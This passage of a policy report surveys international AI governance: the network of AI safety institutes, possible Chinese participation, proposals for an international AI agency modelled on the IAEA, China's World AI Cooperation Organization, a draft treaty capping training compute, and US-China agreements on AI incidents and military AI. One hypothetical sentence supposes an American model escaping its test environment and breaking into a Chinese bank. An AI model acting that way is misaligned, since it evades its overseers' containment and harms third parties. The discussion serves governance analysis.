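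The folic acid result would have stayed useful even if the agreement had never been restored. Test results for an AI model become outdated much faster, because developers replace the model within months. The institutes' test software is perhaps more like the fences in Russia, since the owners of both can keep using and repairing them without their partners.

The science agreement and the institute network both survived by narrowing their scope. This can keep the parties in the habit of cooperating, but it can also remove the most important topics. The science agreement, for example, no longer covers AI.

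### Could China join?

China created its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. It brings together existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Laboratory. At its launch it looked more like a way for China to take part in international discussions than a single government laboratory. But its members have technical expertise. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has published tests of dangerous capabilities in frontier models.

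Chinese researchers can already read the network's guide and run its public tests. Membership would give them a say in the next guide, and it could give other governments Chinese results to compare with their own. The obvious first project would be for American and Chinese institutes to test the same open model separately and then explain any differences in their results, as the network did with Llama. Both sides would learn whether their scores mean the same thing without having to reveal any secrets.

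Even this would be politically difficult. When CAISI tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the results as proof of American dominance, so Chinese officials have little reason to consider the institute neutral. American officials would worry about teaching a rival better elicitation, since a method that reveals a model's full ability to attack networks also shows how to use that ability. The two governments could discuss a joint exercise through their new AI dialogue and channel for AI incidents if someone proposed one.

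Shared access to unreleased models is much less likely. The White House worried about letting British testers see new models before American systems were secure, and Britain is one of America's closest allies. The present arrangement also favours the United States. American testers can download many of China's best models once they are released, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs in China. Beijing could reasonably ask for something in return before opening its unreleased models, and Washington would find it hard to offer equivalent access.

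Each country could instead test its own unreleased models at home, using agreed methods, and share the scores with the other. Neither would have to hand over a model, and the agreed methods would help honest governments understand each other's results. But the methods would not reveal whether a government had omitted a bad result or tested a weaker version.

### Does the network survive because it decides nothing?

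A sceptic could say that the network has lasted only because it requires so little of its members, and that its survival is therefore weak evidence that the design is workable. It does not license or ban models, and its guide sets no score at which a model is too dangerous to release. It dropped "safety" from its name when the word became awkward, and governments can ignore its advice without penalty. When the White House restricted British access, the network had no power to object.

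The best reply is that other people need measurements to make their decisions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers' tests to be valid and reproducible, as the network's guide points out, and regulators can judge those tests against an agreed method. The British institute has also influenced governments directly. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules with some similarities to the British approach. The administration was thus learning from the institute, although it distrusted the institute and disliked international AI regulation.

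This reply works only for tests that somebody can run. A government that cannot get the model cannot use even an excellent method, and the July guide does not yet cover agents, which caused the British institute's own incident. The network is therefore useful, but its role is smaller than its original name suggested.

Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concludes instead that governments should make independent testing mandatory, because an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth". The EU's AI Act goes some way towards this by letting the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. Britain could likewise ban the sale of untested models. Companies that wanted to sell there could then no longer refuse testing, but the US government could still block it. If it put a model under export control, Anthropic could not give the model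 to British testers, whatever British law said, and would have to keep it out of the British market.

### How joint testing fares when relations change

Early access to a model requires cooperation at every launch from the developer, its government and a testing institute that can keep the model secure, whereas publishing a test method requires cooperation only once, from its authors. These differences also matter when a sponsor wants to leave.

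| Item | Who can stop it, and how fast | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Any institute can stop contributing at once; nobody can recall published work | Guides and software |
| Unpublished findings | Each institute, at once | Whatever the others have already received |
| Staff exchanges | Either government, within days or weeks | Skills and personal contacts |
| Unreleased models | The developer or its government, within a day | Results that lose value as new models appear |

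Joint tests can also support either cooperation or competition with China. Britain and the United States learned from their joint test of Kimi K3 about a possible danger and about how far behind a competitor was. If relations with China improved, the two sides could use such tests to discuss a shared risk, but if relations worsened, American officials could cite the same score to argue for tighter chip controls.

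Published methods would work under all three reversals because any institute can use them alone. In a period of engagement, China could use them without joining the network, but membership or shared model access would need new negotiations. A breakdown in relations between the United States and China would hardly affect the network's membership, but it might make Washington more protective of unreleased models if officials feared that secrets would leak through an ally.

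An alliance split would do the most damage. The other nine members could keep the guide, the software and their separate agreements, such as those Britain made with Australia and Germany in 2026. They could still test open models, but they would discover new dangers late. The British institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If American developers stopped selling their strongest models abroad, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos 5.1, allied testers might have to wait about that long for an open model of similar ability. By then, their governments would have lost much of the time they needed to fix hospitals' and banks' software before attackers could use the same capability.

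## An international agency for AI

People who want a body more powerful than the network of safety institutes often ask for "an IAEA for AI". According to Belfield, academics, companies, governments and the Pope all raised the idea in 2023. The phrase covers at least five jobs, some of which require much more from rival governments than others.

### Five jobs under one name

*Scientific assessment* means gathering the evidence on what AI can do and how dangerous it is. *Standard-setting* means agreeing on how developers should test and protect their models. *Inspection* means checking, in person or remotely, that developers comply with those standards. An agency with *licensing* powers could forbid a training run or the release of a model. In *joint research*, governments pay for a shared laboratory.

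| Job | A body that does something similar | What has to be true for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Some governments keep paying a small staff |
| Standard-setting | International Civil Aviation Organization | Regulators in the main markets adopt the standards |
| Inspection | International Atomic Energy Agency | The United States and China admit inspectors, and funding lasts |
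| Licensing | International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-ocean mining | The leading developers' governments take part, accept inspection and obey a refusal |
| Joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Members pay for decades and trust the host country |

The total cost of an international AI agency would be a relatively small obstacle. The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year. Chatham House, a London think tank, cites industry estimates that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, roughly a thousand times as much. But the United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, and an AI agency that relied as heavily on one member would lose about a quarter of its budget if that member left.

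### Belfield's proposed agency

Belfield's International AI Agency would have three tasks modelled on the IAEA's: writing safety and security standards for frontier AI, monitoring compliance, and promoting research and wider access to the technology. The last task would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join. Licensing would stay with national regulators, who might eventually have to approve the largest training runs in advance. The agency would check that no government was undercutting the others.

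It would develop from existing bodies in five phases.

1. The safety institutes test a new generation of frontier models.
2. Their network sets up secure ways to exchange data, and members begin to specialise.
3. Governments turn the results into common standards at AI summits.
4. Monitoring begins. At first this could mean checking that companies have published the safety policies they promised, with remote technical checks to follow.
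5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres. To protect trade secrets, they might examine only randomly chosen chips, to see whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring.

The institutes have completed the first phase and made a fair start on the second, but the third has stalled. In Seoul in May 2024, governments said they hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready before the Paris summit. The Paris declaration of February 2025 set no thresholds.

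Critics of the nuclear comparison say that governments agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about the danger of AI. Belfield expects test results to settle part of that disagreement. But in June 2026 the US government was worried enough about two Anthropic models to put them under export controls. Evidence of danger can therefore lead a government to keep a model from foreigners instead of leading to the shared rules Belfield hoped for.

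Belfield also doubts that China would join at first, because of general hostility, Chinese anger over chip controls and American fears of espionage. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies is more likely, with access to chips as the reward for membership. That agency would depend on the US government for the chips and for access to most of the developers it was meant to monitor.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a less intrusive organisation that would certify whole countries, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities. Foreign officials would examine a country's regulator but not its data centres. Beijing and Washington might find this easier to accept, since no outsider would need to see a model. But a government could be certified because its paperwork was excellent, even if it enforced its rules poorly.

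### What the United Nations has set up

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and write an annual report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

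In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach. The United States has no veto there, so the panel went ahead, with two American and two Chinese scientists among its members. Scientific assessment can therefore proceed without the leading developer's government, but a panel without official support has to rely for evidence on what American companies choose to publish or share.

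Chatham House is sceptical of the UN's role, citing spending cuts, a lack of technical staff, and a habit of negotiating by consensus that can water down any text. These are good reasons to doubt that the UN could regulate AI developers, but they matter less for the panel, which can describe a risk without asking 193 governments to act on it.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, announced plans for a separate organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry describes the organisation as an independent intergovernmental body for promoting cooperation and global governance.

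Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia were among the first signatories. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts ten African members. Iran, Vietnam, Brunei, Sudan and Togo signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China became the first country to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved it on 6 November (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). By then the organisation had 38 founding members but was still being set up, the foreign ministry said in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

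The official accounts mention no power to inspect, license or punish anyone. In *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua, Sun and Zhou (2026) list the organisation's priorities as providing training and technology to developing countries, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work. They add that membership will not place unnecessary limits on any country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. The organisation would therefore do some joint research and perhaps some standard-setting.

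*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault et al., 2026) compares the Chinese plan with 14 other AI governance bodies and documents. Each one's score is its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness minus its emphasis on rights and safety. The Chinese plan scored +2, the UN's two bodies together scored 0, the network of safety institutes scored −1 and the EU's AI Act scored −2. On a separate five-point scale for organisational machinery, the Chinese plan scored 1, the lowest in the set. The paper was written before the agreement was signed, and the agreement has since added decision procedures and membership rules. The paper also compares a founding statement with finished laws, and founding statements tend to make generous promises.

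Joining WAICO could hurt members that also want American technology. *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (Silva, 2026) describes Brazil's membership as a hedge between China and the United States. Analysts quoted in *Indonesia's AI ambitions test US-China balancing act* (Yuniar, 2026) warned that Indonesia could lose access to American models. The American chip rule of November 2026 covered both countries, though BIS cited diversion, not membership, as its reason. India stayed out, and *The geopolitics of AI* (The Week, 2026) raises the concern that this leaves it with less influence over future rules.

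### American withdrawals and the Shenzhen speech

The United States has been leaving international bodies since Trump returned to office. In 2025 he announced its departure from the World Health Organization, the Paris climate agreement and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. *Can Multilateralism's Legitimacy Crisis Be Fixed with More Representation?* (Fernández, 2026) recounts that he announced a much larger set of withdrawals in January 2026, on the grounds that the bodies no longer served American interests. The list had 66 bodies, 31 of them part of the UN system.

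The list included the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the usual model for a scientific panel on AI. It did not include the IAEA, whose inspectors mostly visit other countries' nuclear plants. The administration may therefore be more tolerant of an agency that restrains other states, though one omission is weak evidence.

Two reports differ on what kind of AI regulation Trump opposed in his speech to Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026), in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, report that he opposed "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. An opponent of globalist regulation could still accept strict American rules or an agreement with one other government, whereas an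 opponent of robust regulation would probably reject those too. Either position would make an international licensing agency harder to establish.

Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), in China's account of their meeting that day, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but the account describes no mechanism. The two governments had agreed on an AI dialogue in September, so the administration seems willing to discuss AI risks with its main rival but not to give an organisation powers.

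Chatham House argues that Beijing cannot accept inspections that would reveal its confidential models and training methods to outsiders. If so, inspection would fail even with a future American president's support, unless inspectors could work without seeing the models.

### How the atomic agency got its powers

The most ambitious proposal for nuclear control came first. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, told the UN that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining, and license and inspect the rest. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishing a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

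The Soviet Union had no bomb yet, and under the plan it would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its programme while the United States still had a monopoly. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban and destroy nuclear weapons and then discuss controls, with the veto intact. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Soviet opposition then blocked it in the Security Council.

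Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Soviet scientists tested one four years later. But the dispute over who should disarm first would recur with AI. If a plan put inspectors into Chinese data centres while American chip controls continued, Beijing would see it much as Moscow saw Baruch's plan.

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency with a narrower purpose. It would collect nuclear material from the countries that had it and supply it to other countries for peaceful use. No country would have to give up its weapons. Soviet officials objected, correctly, that civilian reactors would also produce material for bombs, but they joined the negotiations. Governments agreed on the agency's statute in 1956, and it started work the next year.

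The agency's early inspections were weak. Its first general rules, in 1961, covered only reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, and the Soviet Union opposed stronger ones until about 1963. It then began to support them, largely because it feared a West German bomb. The United States also wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, and in August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts of a non-proliferation treaty. They left the article on inspection blank because they had not agreed on it, and filled it in the following January.

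Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia seven weeks after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968. The treaty still came into force in 1970. The next year, the International Atomic Energy Agency's board approved a model agreement that put all nuclear material in member countries without nuclear weapons under inspection. Iran accepted safeguards based on this model in 1974.

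### Whether rivalry rules out an agency

Rivals can build an inspectorate together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear technology while backing opposite sides in several wars. But they built it to inspect other countries. The treaty exempted both of them from inspection, although each later volunteered some civilian plants.

The same exemption would ruin most AI inspectorates. An agency that exempted the United States and China would cover roughly a fifth of the world's AI compute, based on Kahl's estimates of the two countries' shares, and little frontier development. It might still help keep dangerous models away from smaller states and criminals, which both governments say they want, but it could not reassure either government about the other.

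Rivals have also worked together in other organisations during the Cold War:

- In 1955 the UN set up a scientific committee on radiation with American and Soviet members. Its reports on fallout gave both governments a common set of facts before they banned most nuclear tests in 1963.
- The Soviet Union proposed eradicating smallpox through the World Health Organization in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. Americans later provided much of the leadership and money. The last natural case was in 1977.
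- The International Civil Aviation Organization managed for more than two decades without the Soviet Union, which joined in 1970.

An AI inspectorate would be harder than any of these, because each rival would have to expose the work it was competing on. With vaccination, neither superpower lost anything from the other's work. The radiation committee is a much closer match for the UN's AI panel, and it suggests that scientific assessment can continue even when relations between rivals are bad.

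Chatham House thinks durable AI governance may come only after a crisis makes doing nothing riskier. Soviet policy on inspections softened soon after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which gives this view some support. But Baruch presented his plan ten months after Hiroshima, when the danger was already clear, and it still failed. A crisis may persuade governments that they need an agency without making them agree on its terms.

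### How often international organisations die

Larger samples avoid the problem of hand-picked precedents. In *Death of International Organizations* (2020), Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 and found that about 39 per cent had ceased to exist. In *What Kills International Organisations?* (2021), she found that outside shocks such as wars were often the immediate cause, and that new, small and loosely organised bodies were most vulnerable.

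Many international organisations survive but do very little. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) examined 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. About 52 per cent were working, 10 per cent were dead and 38 per cent were "zombies", which still held meetings or employed staff but made little progress towards their goals. Organisations that could attract good staff and let them act independently were more likely to be working.

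In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found about 200 withdrawals by states from 493 international organisations since 1945, which is few for about 70 years. States were more likely to leave when their views had moved away from other members' or when an important member had already left. Nationalist governments were not the main explanation. Argentina announced its decision to leave the World Health Organization about two weeks after Trump announced the United States' withdrawal, which fits the pattern of states following an important member.

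By these measures, the World AI Cooperation Organization's fairly large membership and permanent headquarters improve its prospects, while its newness weakens them. Gray's results suggest that its staff's ability to act independently of the Chinese government will also matter. If they can't, the organisation may survive for decades as what Gray calls a "zombie", which keeps operating but makes little progress toward its goals.

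These studies cannot give the odds that an AI agency would survive. The 39 per cent figure covers two centuries, so it does not directly measure the chance of surviving ten years. Some of the organisations that died were also replaced. The League of Nations dissolved in 1946, for example, but the UN took over much of its work. The economic organisations in Gray's study mostly dealt with trade, and none had to inspect the most valuable secrets of its two strongest members.

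The samples also leave out every organisation that governments proposed but never founded, such as Baruch's authority. Survival rates therefore don't measure the risk that an AI inspectorate is never founded, which may be the largest risk it faces.

The withdrawal figures also predate the recent American departures. Trump's January 2026 list of bodies to leave was about a third as long as the full list of withdrawals von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found. The comparison is loose, because some bodies on Trump's list were UN offices or informal groups that their study would not have counted, but it still shows that past rates are a poor guide to what the United States will do.

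### If the United States stays out

The UN panel is already working without American support. Standards could also work without it if a market as large as the European Union required them, though American companies would have less reason to follow them at home.

Inspection would lose most of its value. Members could still inspect American-owned data centres on their own territory, including those in the Gulf and Malaysia. American developers could respond by doing their frontier training at home, and Washington could refuse chips to countries that admitted the inspectors. A licensing agency would fare even worse. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining the deep seabed, and an American company applied for one within a week. The United States had never joined the International Seabed Authority, which most countries regard as responsible for issuing such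 permits.

A joint laboratory without the United States could study safety or build AI for medicine, but its members would struggle to pay for a frontier model.

American absences from international bodies have often been temporary. The United States left UNESCO in 1984, returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. It is due to leave for the third time on 31 December 2026. An AI agency could make a return easier by letting American scientists and companies take part without their government. One precedent is the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre near Vienna that American and Soviet scientists helped to found in 1972. When the US National Academy of Sciences withdrew under the Reagan administration, another American academy took its place.

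### If two rival agencies form and relations improve

Suppose the network of safety institutes grows into an agency for US allies, as Belfield expects, and the World AI Cooperation Organization becomes a working body. If Washington and Beijing decided to cooperate a few years later, merging the two agencies would probably be the wrong aim. The first would have expertise in testing models for danger and the second in spreading AI in poorer countries, and each would have a director, a host city and staff with jobs to protect.

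Scientific assessment would be the easiest job to combine. The agencies could write a joint report or leave the work to the UN panel, which already includes scientists from both countries. They could then combine their work on standards, starting with joint exercises like those the safety institutes have already run on open models.

Western Europe already had its own nuclear inspectorate, Euratom, when the non-proliferation treaty required IAEA inspections, and European governments did not want to abolish it. Under an agreement that took effect in 1977, Euratom kept its inspectors and the IAEA checked their findings. A Chinese and an allied inspectorate could check each other's work in a similar way, but China's organisation currently has no inspectors. Even if relations improved, the allied agency would have no counterpart, and the two governments would have to negotiate inspection inside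 China from scratch.

At most, each side could recognise the other's licences for models. That requires great trust in the other regulator, and either side could withdraw its recognition at any time.

Joint research between rival powers works better as an exchange between separate laboratories than as a merger. CERN opened in 1954, and the Soviet Union and its allies founded a rival laboratory at Dubna two years later. The two began exchanging scientists during the Cold War and remained separate after it ended. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 over the war in Ukraine, but kept its agreement with Dubna. Dubna's separate legal identity as an international institute let scientists keep a channel open despite the break between their governments.

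All of this would be easier if countries could belong to both agencies. The Chinese organisation says it allows that. If Washington made members choose one in return for chips, fewer officials would know how both worked.

### The five jobs compared

| Job | Whose cooperation does it need? | Who can stop it alone, and how fast? | What remains when a sponsor leaves? | Can it serve the opposite purpose? |
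|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Scientists and a few paying governments; developers, for unpublished evidence | Nobody outright; a large funder can slow it within a budget year | Reports and a group of experts | Yes: evidence of danger can justify shared rules or secrecy |
| Standard-setting | Technical experts, then regulators | Any government can ignore a standard at once, but only for itself | Published standards | Yes: a safety standard can also keep out a rival's products |
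| Inspection | The host government and data-centre owners, at every visit | The host, within a day | Records, trained staff and perhaps a legal duty | Yes: the same records can reassure a rival or help it choose targets |
| Licensing | Every government with a leading developer, continuously | The United States or China, by issuing its own permits | National licensing laws, if members passed them | Yes: the power to approve a model is also the power to exclude a competitor |
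| Joint research | The host and the main funders, for years | The host, at once; a large funder, within a budget year | Computers, staff and copies of the results | Partly: the host could take over the site for a national project |

An international agency could assess the science and publish standards under all three reversals. If the United States and China were engaging with each other, this work could give their negotiators a common starting point. If relations broke down, the Chinese and American members of the agency's scientific panel might be pressured to resign, but the remaining members could still write its report.

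No agency exists yet to carry out inspections, so they would require new negotiations even if the United States and China were engaging with each other. Once established, an agency could keep inspecting third countries after relations broke down, as the IAEA did during the Cold War. Inspections inside the United States and China would stop whenever the host government refused a visit. Licensing would fail sooner, because a government that wanted to leave the system could approve its own developers' models the same day.

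An alliance split would most harm an agency of US allies, which would lose the American developers it monitored and the chips it offered as a reward. The World AI Cooperation Organization might gain members, especially if countries under American chip restrictions wanted another supplier. It could offer them training and Chinese chips, but so far it has no way to tell them whether a Chinese model is safe.

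## Agreements to limit frontier AI and to report incidents

An inspectorate can only enforce rules that governments have already accepted. For frontier AI, these could range from a ban on large training runs to a promise to warn a rival about an accident. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one of the strictest sets of rules, in fifteen articles with a commentary on each. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on one of the loosest, in three sentences of a summit statement.

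### What the draft agreement would forbid

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. They think developers are not on track to keep a superintelligent system under control. Their November 2025 draft would postpone superintelligence until someone works out how to build it safely, which could take decades.

The draft limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations, or *FLOP*, used. It bans any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, who check that the code uses only approved techniques. Smaller runs need no permission.

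Developers had already passed this ceiling when the draft appeared. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and 50 to 100 models were over the ceiling by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They set the ceiling low because training methods keep improving, and the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. People could keep using existing models, but could not train any of them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

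Each country would have 120 days to put every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities. An H100 is about as fast as an H200, so the limit is roughly a fiftieth of the amount BIS calls "significant" in its November 2026 rule. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to reach the banned level. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Smaller groups of chips might have to move, and their owners would then use them over the internet.

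Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Normally, members could buy chips from one another but would not sell them to outsiders.

The draft adds checks on how members use their chips. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could allow only slow cables. They could also watch power consumption or repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

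The most controversial part of the draft restricts research. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, a limit on compute would soon allow the models it was meant to prevent. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient chips, training spread over scattered computers, and better training methods for general models. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

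Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. They admit that a few people with ordinary computers and a new approach would be much harder to notice.

### Two governments in charge

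An Executive Council would run the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work. In an emergency the director-general, acting alone, could change the limits for up to thirty days.

Other countries could join but would have no vote. Amendments would take effect as soon as the council's members agreed on them, so Denmark or Japan could be bound by terms it had never accepted. Because Taiwan's status is disputed, Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound without signing, as it does with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

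The council's unanimity rule weakens inspections. A member that suspects a hidden data centre can ask for a *challenge inspection*, and the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. But the whole council has to approve the inspection, and the host has to approve the inspectors, so China and the United States could each veto an inspection on their own territory. To compensate, the draft relies heavily on each country's own satellites, spies and informants.

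Enforcement begins with sanctions and could end with sabotage or air strikes on data centres, including those of countries that never joined. Members would promise not to treat such attacks as aggression. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. The article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Many lawyers would reject the argument, and a country that had never signed would have good reason to do the same.

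Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for these measures does not exist, and sketch six stages as one possible path. In the first two, the American and Chinese leaders would make joint declarations, set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits in the third stage and apply them in the fourth. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence. The two governments have so far done a small part of the first two stages.

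### Slowing down without a ban

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026 that proposed milder limits. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Amodei outlined an American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. Developers would have to assess the risks of their frontier models and give outside evaluators access, and the government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

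A wait of that length would use up a third to a half of the six-month lead that Sullivan estimated. If Chinese developers did not also wait, two or three such delays could use up all of it, so Amodei's argument for slowing down depends on controls that also slow China.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

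A capability limit is closer to what people fear than a limit on FLOP, but it is harder for a rival to check. An inspector can estimate FLOP from the number of chips and the hours they ran, whereas measuring perplexity requires access to the model. American companies might give each other that access, but it is hard to imagine them giving it to the Chinese government.

### What Washington and Beijing promised in September

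ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' separate accounts of the incident channel and the dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House, in its fact sheet, promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs promises it "in November 2026".

Washington's name for the talks, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, is misleading because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for all AI. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the U.S. formulation", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). This courtesy is harmless in a summit statement but would cause trouble in a treaty. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence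 as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, while the White House now uses the word for all AI, including chatbots.

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two countries' trade negotiators had discussed AI just before the summit, which is probably why both accounts refer to the "next" exchange. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the dialogue now existed and that the governments were still establishing the incident channel. It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. Trump and Xi did talk about AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but a conversation between leaders does not replace officials working through an agenda.

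Neither government has published rules for the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. Suppose an American model escaped its test environment and broke into a Chinese bank. A warning would help the bank but also reveal to Beijing what the model could do. Officials are more likely to send one if they have already agreed on what it must contain.

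The two sides also stress different things. According to Sputnik's Chinese-language service, Xi spoke at the White House on 24 September about preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control, and said the two countries should not be on guard against each other. China then called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Bessent has talked more about risks and misunderstandings.

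According to the Chinese account, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This separate promise may prove more useful in a crisis, because the memorandum would help if an AI system caused a military accident, regardless of what either government called the technology.

### The human role in military decisions

The Shenzhen meeting produced a further understanding, though the public account of it is largely Bessent's. In an interview on 20 November, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described it both as an understanding that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and as one that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

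The first version would cover a warship's automatic defences, which may have only seconds to react to a missile, while the second would exclude most armed drones. "Involved" is just as vague, since it could mean choosing the target or pressing a button to accept the computer's choice. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

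In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had made a narrower agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting. Neither that agreement nor the Shenzhen understanding includes a way to check compliance. An inspector who examined a drone could not tell whether its software would wait for human approval in wartime, because the owner could change the software after the inspection.

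These promises still have some value. An officer who objects to handing a decision to a machine can cite the president's promise, and a commander who ignores that promise risks embarrassing the president. But Bessent also said in the interview that America's technological lead was its best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, so the understanding has not made the administration less keen to stay ahead.

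### What both designs assume

The draft agreement and the dialogue depend on the same three geopolitical premises, but the agreement requires them to hold much more strongly.

These agreements require both governments to fear the same outcome. An incident channel requires only that neither wants to mistake an accident for an attack. A ban requires each government to fear superintelligence more than it fears the other building it first. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025. Xi's remarks about human control and Bessent's about Chinese models are compatible with serious concern, but the two could fear different disasters.

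Each government also has to be able to check that the other is complying. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s is very hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. The draft therefore relies on informants to reveal smaller sites. Members would have to protect anyone who reported a violation and offer asylum to informants from other countries. Beijing has no obvious reason to let Washington shelter Chinese engineers who revealed state secrets.

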